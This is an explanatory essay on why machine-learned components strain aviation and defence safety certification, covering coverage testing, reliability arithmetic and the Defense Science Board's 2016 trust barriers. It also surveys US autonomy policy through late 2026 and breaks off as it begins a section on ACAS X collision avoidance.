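# Machine-Learned Autonomy and the Demand for Human-Understandable Behaviour in Safety Certification

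## What certification asks for and why learned components do not fit

Safety certification is an authority's formal finding that a product meets the safety rules for its intended use. Airliners, medical devices and railway signals all go through some version of it. When a product contains software, the finding has long depended on engineers writing down what the system must do, building it, and then showing the authority that it does everything specified and nothing else.

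Machine learning breaks with that practice because engineers fit a learned component's behaviour to data instead of writing it out. The usual example is a neural network trained to find pedestrians in camera images, where no engineer could state the rule it uses. Autonomous machines, which choose their own actions within some task, rely on such components to see and increasingly to steer. In 2016 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, raised a second problem, that the people around such machines have trouble understanding and predicting them. It is not obvious that the same work can produce both the evidence an authority wants and the understandable behaviour everyone else wants.

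Airborne software is a good place to start, because its rules are old and unusually explicit.

### From hazard to assurance level

Before anybody looks at an aircraft system's code, certification requires engineers to list the ways each function could fail and work out how each failure would affect the aeroplane, its passengers and its crew. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts failures into five classes by severity and limits how often those in all but the mildest class may occur.

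| Class of failure | Typical effect | Permitted average rate per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | About 1 in 1,000 or less | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million or less | B |
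| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion or less | A |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how the figure of one in a billion is derived. The target for all of an aircraft's systems together is one accident per 10 million hours, and this is divided among an assumed 100 or so different failures that could each cause a fatal accident. The resulting target is not excessive, because a large fleet could still suffer such a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite an estimate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each with one system that just meets the target, has about a 10 per cent chance of one within 30 years.

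The letters in the last column are assurance levels. Assurance is the planned work and evidence that justify confidence in a system's safety, and the level sets how rigorous that work must be. Software gets a letter where a pump or a valve would get a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the one-in-a-billion figure, as usually quoted for civil aircraft, excludes software faults. Developers of a level A program claim to have done the work that level requires, without claiming to have measured that the program fails less than once in a billion hours.

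### Requirements, traces and coverage

Certification of airborne software has for decades followed DO-178, a standard from the US avionics body RTCA, now in its third revision, DO-178C. A team from NASA, the FAA, Boeing and the avionics maker Rockwell Collins explains the previous revision in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001).

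Developers start with high-level requirements for what the software must do and refine them into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. Each requirement must be testable. Traceability is the documented link from each requirement to the part of the design that fulfils it and the test that checks it. Tests must cover every high-level requirement at levels A to D, and also every low-level requirement at levels A to C.

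Requirements-based tests can show that software does what its requirements specify, but they may never run code that no requirement calls for. To find such code, developers use structural coverage analysis, which measures which parts of the program those tests exercised. An unexercised part means a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that should not be there. Developers write any additional test from a requirement, because a test written from the code would treat whatever the code does as correct.

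How finely the developers must measure depends on the level. Statement coverage, for levels A to C, means that the tests run every statement at least once. Hayhurst and colleagues give an example of how little this can reveal. A program contains two lines:

- if x > 1 and y = 0, divide z by x
- if z = 2 or y > 1, add 1 to z

The single test x = 2, y = 0, z = 4 runs every statement. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" in the first line, the test would still pass. Levels A and B therefore also call for decision coverage, which requires every decision to come out both true and false during testing.

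Level A software must also meet modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires testers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. MC/DC is a compromise, because testing every combination of n conditions takes 2ⁿ tests. Hayhurst and colleagues cite real avionics code with more than 36 conditions in one expression. Testing every combination of 36 independent conditions would take about 69 billion tests, or nearly 22 years at a hundred tests per second, while MC/DC can be met with 37. NASA lists similar coverage requirements in standards for cars, nuclear plants and spacecraft.

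### Why design evidence carries so much weight

All this is indirect, because it concerns how people built and checked the software. A more direct method would be to run the software for long enough and count the failures. The FAA says direct methods, such as exhaustive testing and inspection, may still suit simple systems. In a complex system, engineers cannot determine all the possible states, or there are too many to test, so they use development assurance instead and apply more rigour where a malfunction could do more harm.

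Testing alone is not a practical way to show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours. If a system fails at a constant rate of p per hour, its chance of running for n hours without failing is about e^(−pn), which drops to 5 per cent when pn reaches ln 20, or about 3. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below p therefore needs about 3/p hours of operation without a failure. For a rate of one in a billion, that is 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying continuously would need about 342 years, and a single failure would lengthen the test.

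Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument, in which an observer starts with some degree of belief and updates it. After t₀ hours without failure, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance that the system survives a further t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand hours without failure therefore imply only a 50% chance of surviving the next thousand, which is weak evidence to offer a regulator.

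Repairing faults as they turn up does not help enough either. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini reproduce from a command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. The frequent faults surface first, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running.

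*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, considers testing many copies at once and testing faster than real time. It uses a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. Testing a single copy against that target would take over a million years, and testing ten thousand copies at once would still take 114 years. Testing faster than real time helps when inputs are infrequent. Software that receives one input a month and needs a tenth of a second to process it would take only 16 days to test. Flight control software receives ten or more inputs a second, which leaves little room to speed up the tests.

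Computing has become far cheaper since, and the sums look less hopeless than they did. A million simulated copies could log 3 billion hours in about four months. But the result would hold only for the inputs that the simulator generated, and Littlewood and Strigini insist that test inputs must be statistically representative of those in service. For a camera above a city street, producing such inputs is most of the problem. (Developers of driverless cars have tried to argue from real miles, which runs into the same arithmetic at a less demanding target.)

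Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, is less pessimistic than most in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that where they can, merely following a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. He grants that quantification is unlikely to be practical in every case.

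None of this shows that design evidence can establish a rate of one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini are equally critical of it. If a development method has succeeded in all n previous projects, an observer with no other information should give the next one a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that probability is 11/12, which is far too low for an aircraft. Assurance levels therefore encode engineering judgement, and learned components fail to fit a practice whose own results nobody could verify to the target figure in advance. This is a reason to be careful about calling the established practice proof, but it does not make learned components safer.

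### A gear warning, written and learned

A neural network is a calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function, such as one that turns any negative number into zero. The results feed the next layer, and the last layer gives the answer, such as a score for "pedestrian". To train the network, engineers run it on examples with known answers, measure the error, adjust all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeat this many times. The program that does the multiplying is short and much the same for any task, so the network's behaviour depends on the weights.

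Suppose an aircraft must sound a warning when it is below 500 feet with its wheels up. A programmer can write this requirement as a single decision, "if height is below 500 and the wheels are up, warn; otherwise stay silent". Three tests give full MC/DC: 300 feet with wheels up, 300 feet with wheels down, and 800 feet with wheels up. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the second and third tests would each have exposed the error.

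Here is an invented network for the same job. The input h is the height in hundreds of feet, and g is 1 when the wheels are up and 0 when they are down. There are two units and an output:

```
a = max(0, 6g − h)
b = max(0, 2g − h)
score = a − 4b − 1
```

A positive score means "warn".

| Height | Wheels | a | b | Score | Network | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 ft | up | 3 | 0 | 2 | warns | yes |
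| 300 ft | down | 0 | 0 | −1 | silent | yes |
| 800 ft | up | 0 | 0 | −1 | silent | yes |
| 150 ft | up | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | warns | yes |
| 50 ft | up | 5.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | silent | no |

The test at 150 feet runs every line, brings both units above zero, uses every weight and produces the right answer. This one test achieves 100 per cent statement coverage, yet the network still gives no warning at 50 feet with the wheels up, where the pilot needs it most. A stricter measure that treats each "max" and the final comparison as decisions that must go both ways would also miss this fault, because the tests at 150 and 800 feet with the wheels up satisfy it.

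The network also passes the three tests from the conventional program, but passing them is much stronger evidence for the program. The program could go silent below 100 feet only if somebody had written a condition that made it do so. That condition would have the same value in all three tests, and the coverage report would flag it. In the network, the fault comes from the size of the −4 relative to the other numbers, so there is no separate line of code to flag.

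Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree. Structural coverage can therefore no longer be used to distinguish a thorough set of tests from a weak one. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop held that year for the US National Science Foundation, also lists the lack of adequate coverage metrics as a weakness of testing for AI systems.

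### The other mismatches

Coverage is the easiest mismatch to demonstrate, but an earlier one arises in the requirements. Anyone can check a requirement such as "below 500 feet with wheels up", but no comparable sentence states what a pedestrian looks like, whether in a raincoat, on crutches or half hidden by a van. *Science of Safe AI* describes semantic properties as typically having no analytical form, which leaves no formula to verify against. Engineers can still write and test a performance requirement, for example that the network must detect a given share of pedestrians within 50 metres. But "pedestrian" is then defined by thousands of images that people have labelled. Because the labels serve as part of the specification, somebody has to check them for gaps as well as errors.

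Learned components also lack traceability. In the conventional program, the comparison with 500 exists because of one phrase in the requirement, and an auditor can point to both. No phrase in the requirement corresponds to −4. In a network of realistic size, a single behaviour depends on a vast number of weights, and each weight affects many behaviours. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018), from the US research organisation the Institute for Defense Analyses, explains that the logic of a traditional algorithm served as the explanation of what it did, whereas machine learning leaves no procedural logic to trace. The paper also acknowledges that conventional software had already become harder for people to understand as systems grew, so the contrast is less sharp than a one-line program suggests.

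Developers can record which data and which training run produced a given set of weights, and aviation's draft rules for neural networks rely heavily on such records. These records help engineers look for the origin of a fault, but an auditor cannot use them to determine which weights fulfil which requirement.

A learned component may also generalise poorly, meaning that it performs badly on inputs it was not trained on, and the gear warning shows how this can go unnoticed. Suppose the engineers had no examples from below 100 feet with the wheels up, which is plausible because pilots avoid that situation. The invented network would have a perfect record on its training data and on any test data gathered in the same way, but nothing in training would have pushed its weights towards the right answer at 50 feet. More tests of the same kind would make the engineers more confident without revealing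 the fault.

A conventional program can also be wrong in a case its programmers forgot, but a reviewer who asks what happens at 50 feet can follow its logic to an answer that also holds at 49 and 51. With a large network, the reviewer can only run the case and learn the answer for that one input. Engineers use the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work, to limit where they claim it behaves well. They can define the domain with ranges of numbers for heights and speeds, but for street scenes they have to describe the world in words, which brings back some of the difficulty of defining "pedestrian".

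The last mismatch comes from converting a trained network to run in the aircraft. Engineers train networks on powerful computers, using software tools that may not be suitable for safety-critical equipment, but the aircraft runs them on a small computer. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that a network can behave subtly differently in the two environments unless the developers control the conversion rigorously. For example, engineers commonly store the weights with fewer digits. If the 6 in the gear warning became 5.5, the network would stop warning at 450 feet instead of 500. Evidence gathered on the original network would then not describe the one in the aircraft.

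In *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a formal statement of concerns, the standards body SAE International assessed whether existing aerospace standards suit machine learning. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concluded that traditional development assurance does not give enough confidence by itself.

### Frozen networks are not random

Once training has stopped and the weights are fixed, a neural network gives the same output for the same input, provided the hardware does the arithmetic the same way each time. Randomness is therefore not a reason to refuse certification to such a network, though people often cite it as one. If the gear warning is silent at 50 feet today, it will be silent next year given the same input, so a test engineer can reproduce the failure at will. Many faults in conventional software are harder to reproduce.

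A network's error rate reflects how often it receives inputs that it gets wrong. Butler and Finelli made the same point about ordinary software, which gives either a correct or an incorrect answer for each input and appears to fail randomly because the inputs arrive unpredictably. People understandably mistake trained networks for random ones because training usually involves chance, for instance in the starting weights, and two training runs may produce different networks. The outputs also often look like probabilities, and engineers describe performance with error rates.

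Bezzecchi and colleagues call the network's outputs "neither random nor unpredictable". They are right that the outputs are not random. The outputs are also predictable in the statistical sense that they agree with the patterns in the training data, but this gives little help to a person who has to say what the network will do with the next image.

Change during operation is a separate problem from randomness. Engineers train a learned system and then freeze it before use. A learning system keeps adjusting itself in operation, so earlier test evidence becomes outdated. Haugh and colleagues list this among the hard problems of testing because testers would need to repeat tests periodically and predict how later learning might alter the system, whereas traditional testing concerns the system as it is today. The FAA and its European counterpart limit their first approvals to frozen networks.

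### Three things called understanding

The complaint that "nobody understands" a neural network can mean at least three things, and the gear warning separates them.

A system can be understandable in three senses. The first is interpretability, which means that a person can follow its internals. The example network has only two units, so a patient reader can work out by algebra that it gives no warning below 100 feet. The second is explainability, which means that a person can explain a single output. The network gave no warning at 50 feet because the second unit, multiplied by four, outweighed the first. The third is predictability. A pilot who has heard the warning at 300 feet and again at 150 will wrongly expect it at 50, even though nothing about the network is secret. Conversely, most people can predict what a lift will do without knowing how its controller works.

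Haugh and colleagues similarly distinguish explanations by purpose. They argue that explanations can help diagnose a fault, predict behaviour, find the limits of dependable performance, or support trust between people and machines, and that each purpose will generally need a different kind of explanation.

The designer has the strongest case for needing to see the network's internals. An engineer who wants to remove the silence at 50 feet needs to know whether it came from the data, the training or the conversion to the aircraft's computer, and finding out from the outputs alone is slow at best. The certifier needs to predict the network's behaviour across the whole operational design domain, not just in the next case. Reading the internals is one way to do this. A mathematical proof, or a simple device that limits what the network can command, might also be enough, but that is a question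 for evidence. Participants in the *Science of Safe AI* workshop held that a model which gives correct answers for wrong reasons should count as unsafe. This makes sense as a warning about generalisation, since wrong reasons tend to stop producing correct answers when conditions change.

An operator, such as a pilot or a safety driver, has to know what the machine is about to do and when to step in, so an explanation helps only if it arrives in time and is short enough to use. European aviation guidance therefore separates explanations for developers and auditors from explanations for pilots and controllers. An accident investigator has plenty of time and one event to explain, but depends on what the machine recorded.

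Bystanders get the least help in understanding what a machine will do. A pedestrian at a crossing has no training, no display and no access to the design, and can judge the vehicle only by how it moves. *Science of Safe AI* notes that a system can be safe by every technical definition and still seem unsafe to the people near it. An unsafe system can also seem safe, which is probably worse because people may step in front of a machine that looks predictable.

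## The Defense Science Board's 2016 argument

The Defense Science Board is a federal advisory committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice and does not speak for the Department of Defense. In November 2014 the department's head of acquisition, technology and logistics directed the board to identify the scientific, engineering and policy problems holding back military use of autonomy. The board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* appeared in June 2016, although the study team had stopped gathering information in August 2015. The team drew on briefings about military programmes, commercial projects and international activity, so its findings are expert judgements illustrated with examples, not experimental results.

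The board distinguished autonomy from automation. An automated system follows fixed rules without deviation, while an autonomous one can put together different courses of action and choose among them to reach a goal, using what it has recorded about the world, itself and the situation.

### A case for moving faster

Despite its doubts about autonomous machines, the board concluded that the department had to speed up its use of autonomy, because the military value was large and adversaries could get the same technology. One of its examples was a small drone sold on Alibaba for $400, with satellite navigation, a thermal sensor and 18 minutes of flight time.

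The board cared about trust because commanders would not adopt machines they distrusted, except for missions they could not perform any other way. It warned that both over-trust and under-trust lead people to misapply a system, and it wanted trust to match what the system can do. For example, a commander who trusts a reconnaissance drone too much might act on its report from a fog bank that its designers never planned for, while one who trusts it too little might send soldiers to look instead.

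This kind of trust requires engineers to make the system trustworthy when they design it, which is roughly what certification has always checked. It also requires them to give people a way to determine, once the system is in use, whether it is still operating within its "envelope of competence", and to act if it is not. Most of the board's argument concerns this second requirement, which established certification practice does much less to address.

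The board thought armed forces would find this harder than companies do. A warehouse owner can arrange the building to suit the robots and leave the awkward jobs to people. Armed forces have to operate in places they did not arrange, sometimes where they cannot send people, and against an enemy who is trying to make the machines fail.

### Six barriers to trust

The board expected designers to build in competence, reliability and integrity. It worried that six features of teams of people and machines could undercut that work.

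One is that a machine may sense and reason differently from a human. It may use sensors and data that its human teammates lack, and so start from different assumptions about the scene. Its deep neural networks or optimisation algorithms may then reach a decision in a way that no person would. The board gave no example, but suppose a drone's thermal camera detects the warm engine of a truck under camouflage netting, and the drone turns towards it. The operator, watching ordinary video, sees the drone turn towards what looks like a hedge.

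Machines may also be poor at monitoring themselves and their surroundings, which the board called a lack of awareness. Self-awareness can be as simple as a battery gauge, but it is harder for a machine to detect that it has left the conditions its designers assumed. Awareness of surroundings includes noticing ice on a wing, jammed communications or GPS spoofing, in which an enemy transmits false navigation signals. A spoofed aircraft could fly to the wrong place while reporting no problems.

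The board grouped four properties together in its next barrier, and they are the most useful part of the list:

- Observability: the machine makes relevant information about its current state available to the people and machines working with it.
- Predictability: it gives enough advance signs for them to anticipate what it will do.
- Directability: they can intervene, correct it or stop it in time.
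- Auditability: it keeps an unalterable record of the reasoning behind its decisions, in a form that people can follow afterwards.

A driverless supply truck that halts on an empty road is observable if a screen in the vehicle behind shows the object it stopped for. It is predictable if the screen also shows the route it is about to take around the object, and directable if the crew can command it to wait. It is auditable if an investigator can later establish from the log that its software classified a shadow as a crater. Engineers can provide any one of these properties without the others. For example, even a perfect log doesn't help the crew while the truck is moving.

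The board's example of poor mutual understanding of goals came from the 1990s, when many of the airliner accidents associated with automation happened while the crew and the flight computer were pursuing different goals. The crew might be trying to stay on the descent path to the runway while the computer was executing a go-around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. Better training can help, but the board thought future machines might also need a way to infer what the operator was trying to achieve.

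The board next cited ineffective interfaces, such as the computer mouse. Pointing and clicking can be too slow when people and machines have to coordinate in seconds, so the board suggested spoken or written language and better displays.

The last barrier is systems that learn. A machine that changes with experience outgrows the checks that engineers made before it entered service.

Half of this list has little to do with machine learning. Engineers programmed the flight computers of the 1990s by hand, and crews still misjudged what those computers were doing. A clumsy interface or a missing stop command causes just as much trouble on a conventional machine. Making a neural network perfectly interpretable would therefore leave several of the barriers in place. The board also took an older problem from the history of automation. People busy with another task are bad at suddenly taking over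 from a machine in difficulty, whether or not the machine contains a neural network.

### Testing software that learns

The board called the department's testing methods and processes inadequate for software that learns and adapts. Such software behaves differently as it takes in more data, so testers cannot test it exhaustively. There is also no single known right answer to compare its output with, because the software may find a better one with experience. Its behaviour also depends on the order of events it experiences. If two identical drones spent a year learning, one over desert and one over sea, they would then behave differently, and a test of one would be weak evidence about the other. An enemy could also stage misleading events to "mis-train" them.

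Some of these reasons also apply to software that does not learn. Exhaustive testing was already infeasible for conventional avionics, as the example of the 36 conditions showed, and any program that plans deliveries may face several acceptable plans. Learning software differs because it can change after testing.

The board also objected to the department's strong separation of developmental testing, in which engineers check a system as they build it, from operational testing, in which the military tries it under realistic conditions. Commercial developers instead release a core version early, listen to users, and test each addition as it comes. The board wanted the department to take a similar approach, and said that operators would have to stop expecting weapons that "just work" when delivered and put effort into shaping them.

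The Board proposed trying the new methods on logistics software. Planners can score a delivery plan against clear measures, an experienced person can easily judge it, and developers can restore the previous version if an update behaves badly. These are good reasons to start with logistics, but they are also reasons to expect that success there would transfer poorly to a machine choosing targets, where the right answer may be disputed and no one can undo a strike.

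### The proposed remedies

Under the board's plan, engineers would start testing a system during development and continue for as long as it was in service, adding data from each round to the next. They would do much of this testing in simulation, running thousands of random but realistic scenarios and measuring performance statistically. They would then use live tests to confirm that the simulator matched the machine's behaviour at the extremes.

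If a system passes 3,000 randomly chosen scenarios without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than about one scenario in 1,000. That is valuable for a supply planner but falls far short of the evidence that aviation regulators would want for a catastrophic failure, even allowing that a scenario is not the same unit as a flight hour. An enemy also has a strong incentive to create scenarios unlike the ones in the test. If the system keeps learning after the test, the result applies only to the version tested.

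Simulators can also help the operator directly. The board described a robotics competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, where an operator could watch a simulation of the robot's expected movements when the communication link could not provide live updates. This gives people predictability without asking them to understand the robot's internals. It could work for an opaque neural network too, provided that the simulated inputs are close to the real ones. Along similar lines, the Aegis combat system has an additional processor that shows operators the effect of a new function before it goes into the working system. Such a processor can also record inputs and decisions for later analysis. (The board suggested, too, that a simulator on board could check commands against a set of rules before a robot carried them out, which is an early version of the runtime monitor.)

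The board called for red teams, independent groups that attack a system as an adversary would, to work at every stage from first concept to fielding. They are well suited to finding ways to spoof or mis-train a system, which a tester working from a list of requirements may never think to try. But a red team's failure to find vulnerabilities does not prove that none exist, and the board accepted that engineers would miss some before deployment.

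Other remedies address understanding more directly. The board wanted machines to be able to explain what they were doing and why, and operators to be able to clarify a vague order. It was less sure about audit records than its definition of auditability suggests. The board left open whether a "black box" trail explaining a machine's decisions would increase trust. Researchers have since run experiments on the broader question of whether explanations help.

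The board proposed giving machines that learn a training history, comparable to a soldier's service record and rank, so that a new teammate could judge what the machine had experience of. It also proposed that people and machines rehearse missions together. Both ideas are attractive because neither requires people to understand the machine's internals. However, rehearsal only teaches people what to expect on the missions they rehearse. An operator who has watched fifty smooth runs may be the most surprised when the next one goes differently, and repeated success commonly leads to over-trust.

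One recommendation fits learned components badly. The board asked for software that engineers could upgrade in pieces without full regression testing, in which the old tests are repeated on the whole system after a change. That is sound advice where modules are separate and engineers can see what they have altered. But retraining a network may change all its weights, and nobody can tell which behaviours have stayed the same by comparing the old weights with the new. The network may be a separate module in the design, but its users have to retest all of it, along with whatever depends on its outputs.

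### How well the argument holds

A machine can reason unlike a person and still be predictable, as the lift example showed. In the hedge example, the drone surprises its operator mainly because the operator cannot see the engine. A thermal image on the operator's screen would remove much of that surprise without changing how the drone reasons.

The point still partly holds when machines fail. People have a lifetime of practice at guessing how other people err when they are tired or in a hurry, but very little with neural networks. The hypothetical gear warning that sounded at 150 feet and fell silent at 50 failed in a way no pilot would have looked for. The difference in reasoning therefore matters more for anticipating failures, where prediction is most valuable, than for everyday prediction.

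The objection about change is sound, but it applies to fewer cases than the board sometimes implied. Although the board accepted that designers might limit a machine in service to the behaviours it was trained on, it then discussed verification largely as though machines would keep changing. Freezing the weights removes that difficulty, but the machine's surroundings can still change, and a frozen network may then receive inputs on which it generalises badly. That problem belongs under the barrier of weak awareness, because the network's operator needs some sign that conditions are no longer those the tests covered.

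Commentators still conflate the two. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, an article from September 2026, distinguishes static systems from those that keep updating after deployment. It warns that certification of an adaptive weapon may lose its certainty once the weapon meets conditions absent from the tests. But the same is true of a static weapon. With an adaptive weapon, test results can also stop being valid for conditions the testers did cover. The article's battlefield examples, from Ukraine in 2026, involve drones that reportedly attacked without a human operator, and it acknowledges that none of them was adapting to battlefield data.

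People are also opaque. An examiner cannot inspect a trainee pilot's brain, and nobody has to trace each requirement to a group of neurons. The board recognized this when it observed that humans are learning systems we already trust, and it suggested a similar way of qualifying machines as a starting point for research.

If machines could be licensed as people are, the case for interpretability would be considerably weaker, since a licence rests on training, examinations, supervised practice and a record. There are reasons to think licensing would work less well for machines. An examiner who watches a pilot land in a crosswind can infer a good deal about how the pilot would handle a slightly stronger one, because the examiner knows how human skill tends to extend and where it tends to fail. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a new network. A flaw in a network is also present in every copy,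 whereas a pilot's bad habit affects one cockpit at a time. However, engineers can put a frozen network through millions of simulated trials, far more than a pilot could complete, and can replay any failure exactly if they have recorded its inputs. Licensing a machine would have to rely heavily on these advantages to compensate for what the examiner does not know.

Auditability requires a record of the system's inputs, outputs and software version, and also a comprehensible record of its reasoning. The first is ordinary engineering and may let an investigator replay a mistake exactly. The second is much harder to produce when the reasoning consists of millions of multiplications, so the investigator may still be unable to explain why the mistake happened.

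### The board's forecast and the present

The board included a table of capabilities, sorted into those available in 2015, those likely in the near term and those that might come in the long term. It gave no years for the near or long term and defined few of the entries, so the comparison below can only be rough.

| Capability in the board's table | Expected | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing | Near term | In everyday use |
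| Transparent decision logic | Near term | Available for rule-based software, not for large neural networks |
| Observability and directability | Near term | Feasible where designers provide displays and controls, but not universal |
| Navigation in dense, changing surroundings | Long term | Driverless cars do this within limited areas |
| General-purpose reasoning | Long term | Language models do much of this, unevenly |
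| Shared mental models and mutual predictability | Long term | Limited to narrow tasks |

Several of the difficult capabilities came sooner than the board's ordering implied, but the systems that have them still lack the transparent decision logic that the board expected early. Large neural networks supplied these capabilities without any written logic that a person could inspect. A language model can now produce a fluent account of its own decision that might look like the explanation facility the board had in mind, but nothing guarantees that the account matches the calculation that led to the decision.

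Mutual predictability was a good choice for the long-term column because it requires people and the machine to anticipate each other, and each side changes its behaviour in response to the other.

### What US defence policy now requires

The 2012 report of an earlier board task force, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, had already listed operators' lack of trust among the obstacles to using unmanned systems and called for test techniques suited to autonomy. It blamed poor design and hurried deployment for much of the trouble. It also rejected the common practice of assigning machines a "level of autonomy", because this focuses on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator divide the work, which may change during a single mission. The 2016 study kept this interest in how people and machines work together, but made trust more central and paid much more attention to software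 that learns.

The department's main rule on the subject is Directive 3000.09. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012. The 2016 study described that version as not banning lethal autonomous weapons but requiring a more rigorous review before development, extensive testing before fielding, and appropriate human judgement over the use of force.

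The current published text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. Its guidelines aim to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. Inside Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, who led the revision, called it "not a major policy change". *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) explains that commanders and operators must still use such weapons with appropriate care and within the law of war and the weapon's safety rules. Both this version and the previous one also call for controls that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These provisions cover much of observability and directability, but they do not oblige anyone to understand how a neural network reaches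 its outputs.

A 2021 department memo goes further on monitoring. Its six tenets for responsible AI stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit body, examined how ten AI projects were applying the tenets and published its findings on 14 October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main results. Officials on four of the projects said their requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The Defense Science Board had considered such monitoring indispensable for software that learns. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

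The ten projects are a small sample of the more than 300 under way, and some were at an early stage. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But the director of the review pointed out that the memo is not a department instruction, so projects can ignore it without breaking a rule.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued in June 2026, requires AI adopted for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Explainability is not among these requirements. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, which combines the 2016 study's observability and directability. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. None of the four terms covers auditability, although the memorandum holds commanders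 accountable for lawful use, and without records they would have trouble showing what happened.

It defines a robust system as one that maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside its intended operating conditions. The Defense Science Board had asked for machines that detect when they have left those conditions and alert their teammates. Continuing to perform well outside those conditions would be better, but this is the hardest thing to demonstrate for a learned component because engineers have the least evidence about those inputs.

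The same memorandum ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. That article criticised the existing categories because some weapons capable of full autonomy count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to have been published by early December. The president also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI in national security, to be published only "where appropriate".

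US senators have proposed rules closer to the 2016 list. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in the summer of 2026 a Senate panel approved rules specifying what the directive means by appropriate human judgement. Autonomous weapons would have to allow human supervision and intervention, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. These provisions correspond closely to observability, directability and auditability, but they are not law. The requirement to record logic would also be difficult to satisfy literally with a neural network because, as Haugh and colleagues explained in 2018, it has no procedural logic to trace. Developers might record inputs, outputs and version numbers instead and label them as the logic.

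The department already requires some records of this kind for another purpose. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that requires teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. The instruction covers code that people write with AI's help, not the behaviour of autonomous machines. The records trace where software came from but don't explain what it will do.

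The department's unpublished targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine contrasts this with current practice, in which a person initiates the action. It also warns against relying on AI alone, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If practice moves in that direction, operators will depend more on observability, because someone who did not start an action has to find out what the machine is doing before deciding whether to stop it.

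Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring drones and robots into use across the armed forces. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the team setting it up is to prototype a buying process that stresses rapid testing and fielding. The team aims for the command to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

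## A collision-avoidance network that can be checked against a table

Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that warns the crew about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend if a collision threatens. Its intended successor is a family of systems called ACAS X. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, gives vertical instructions, while ACAS Xu, for uncrewed aircraft, can order turns as well. Engineers have proposed neural networks for both, and the ones for ACAS Xu have become a standard test case for researchers who try to prove properties of networks. Each of these networks copies a table of correct answers, so anyone with the table can check whether the network is right.

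### Solving every encounter in advance

The designers of ACAS X model an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the situation changes at every step, partly because of the chosen action and partly by chance. They assign a penalty to each bad outcome, high for a near collision and low for an unnecessary alert. A computer then uses dynamic programming to work backwards through the encounter. It scores the final moments, where the outcome is clear, then scores each possible advisory one step earlier by averaging over the situations that could follow, and repeats this back to the start of the encounter.

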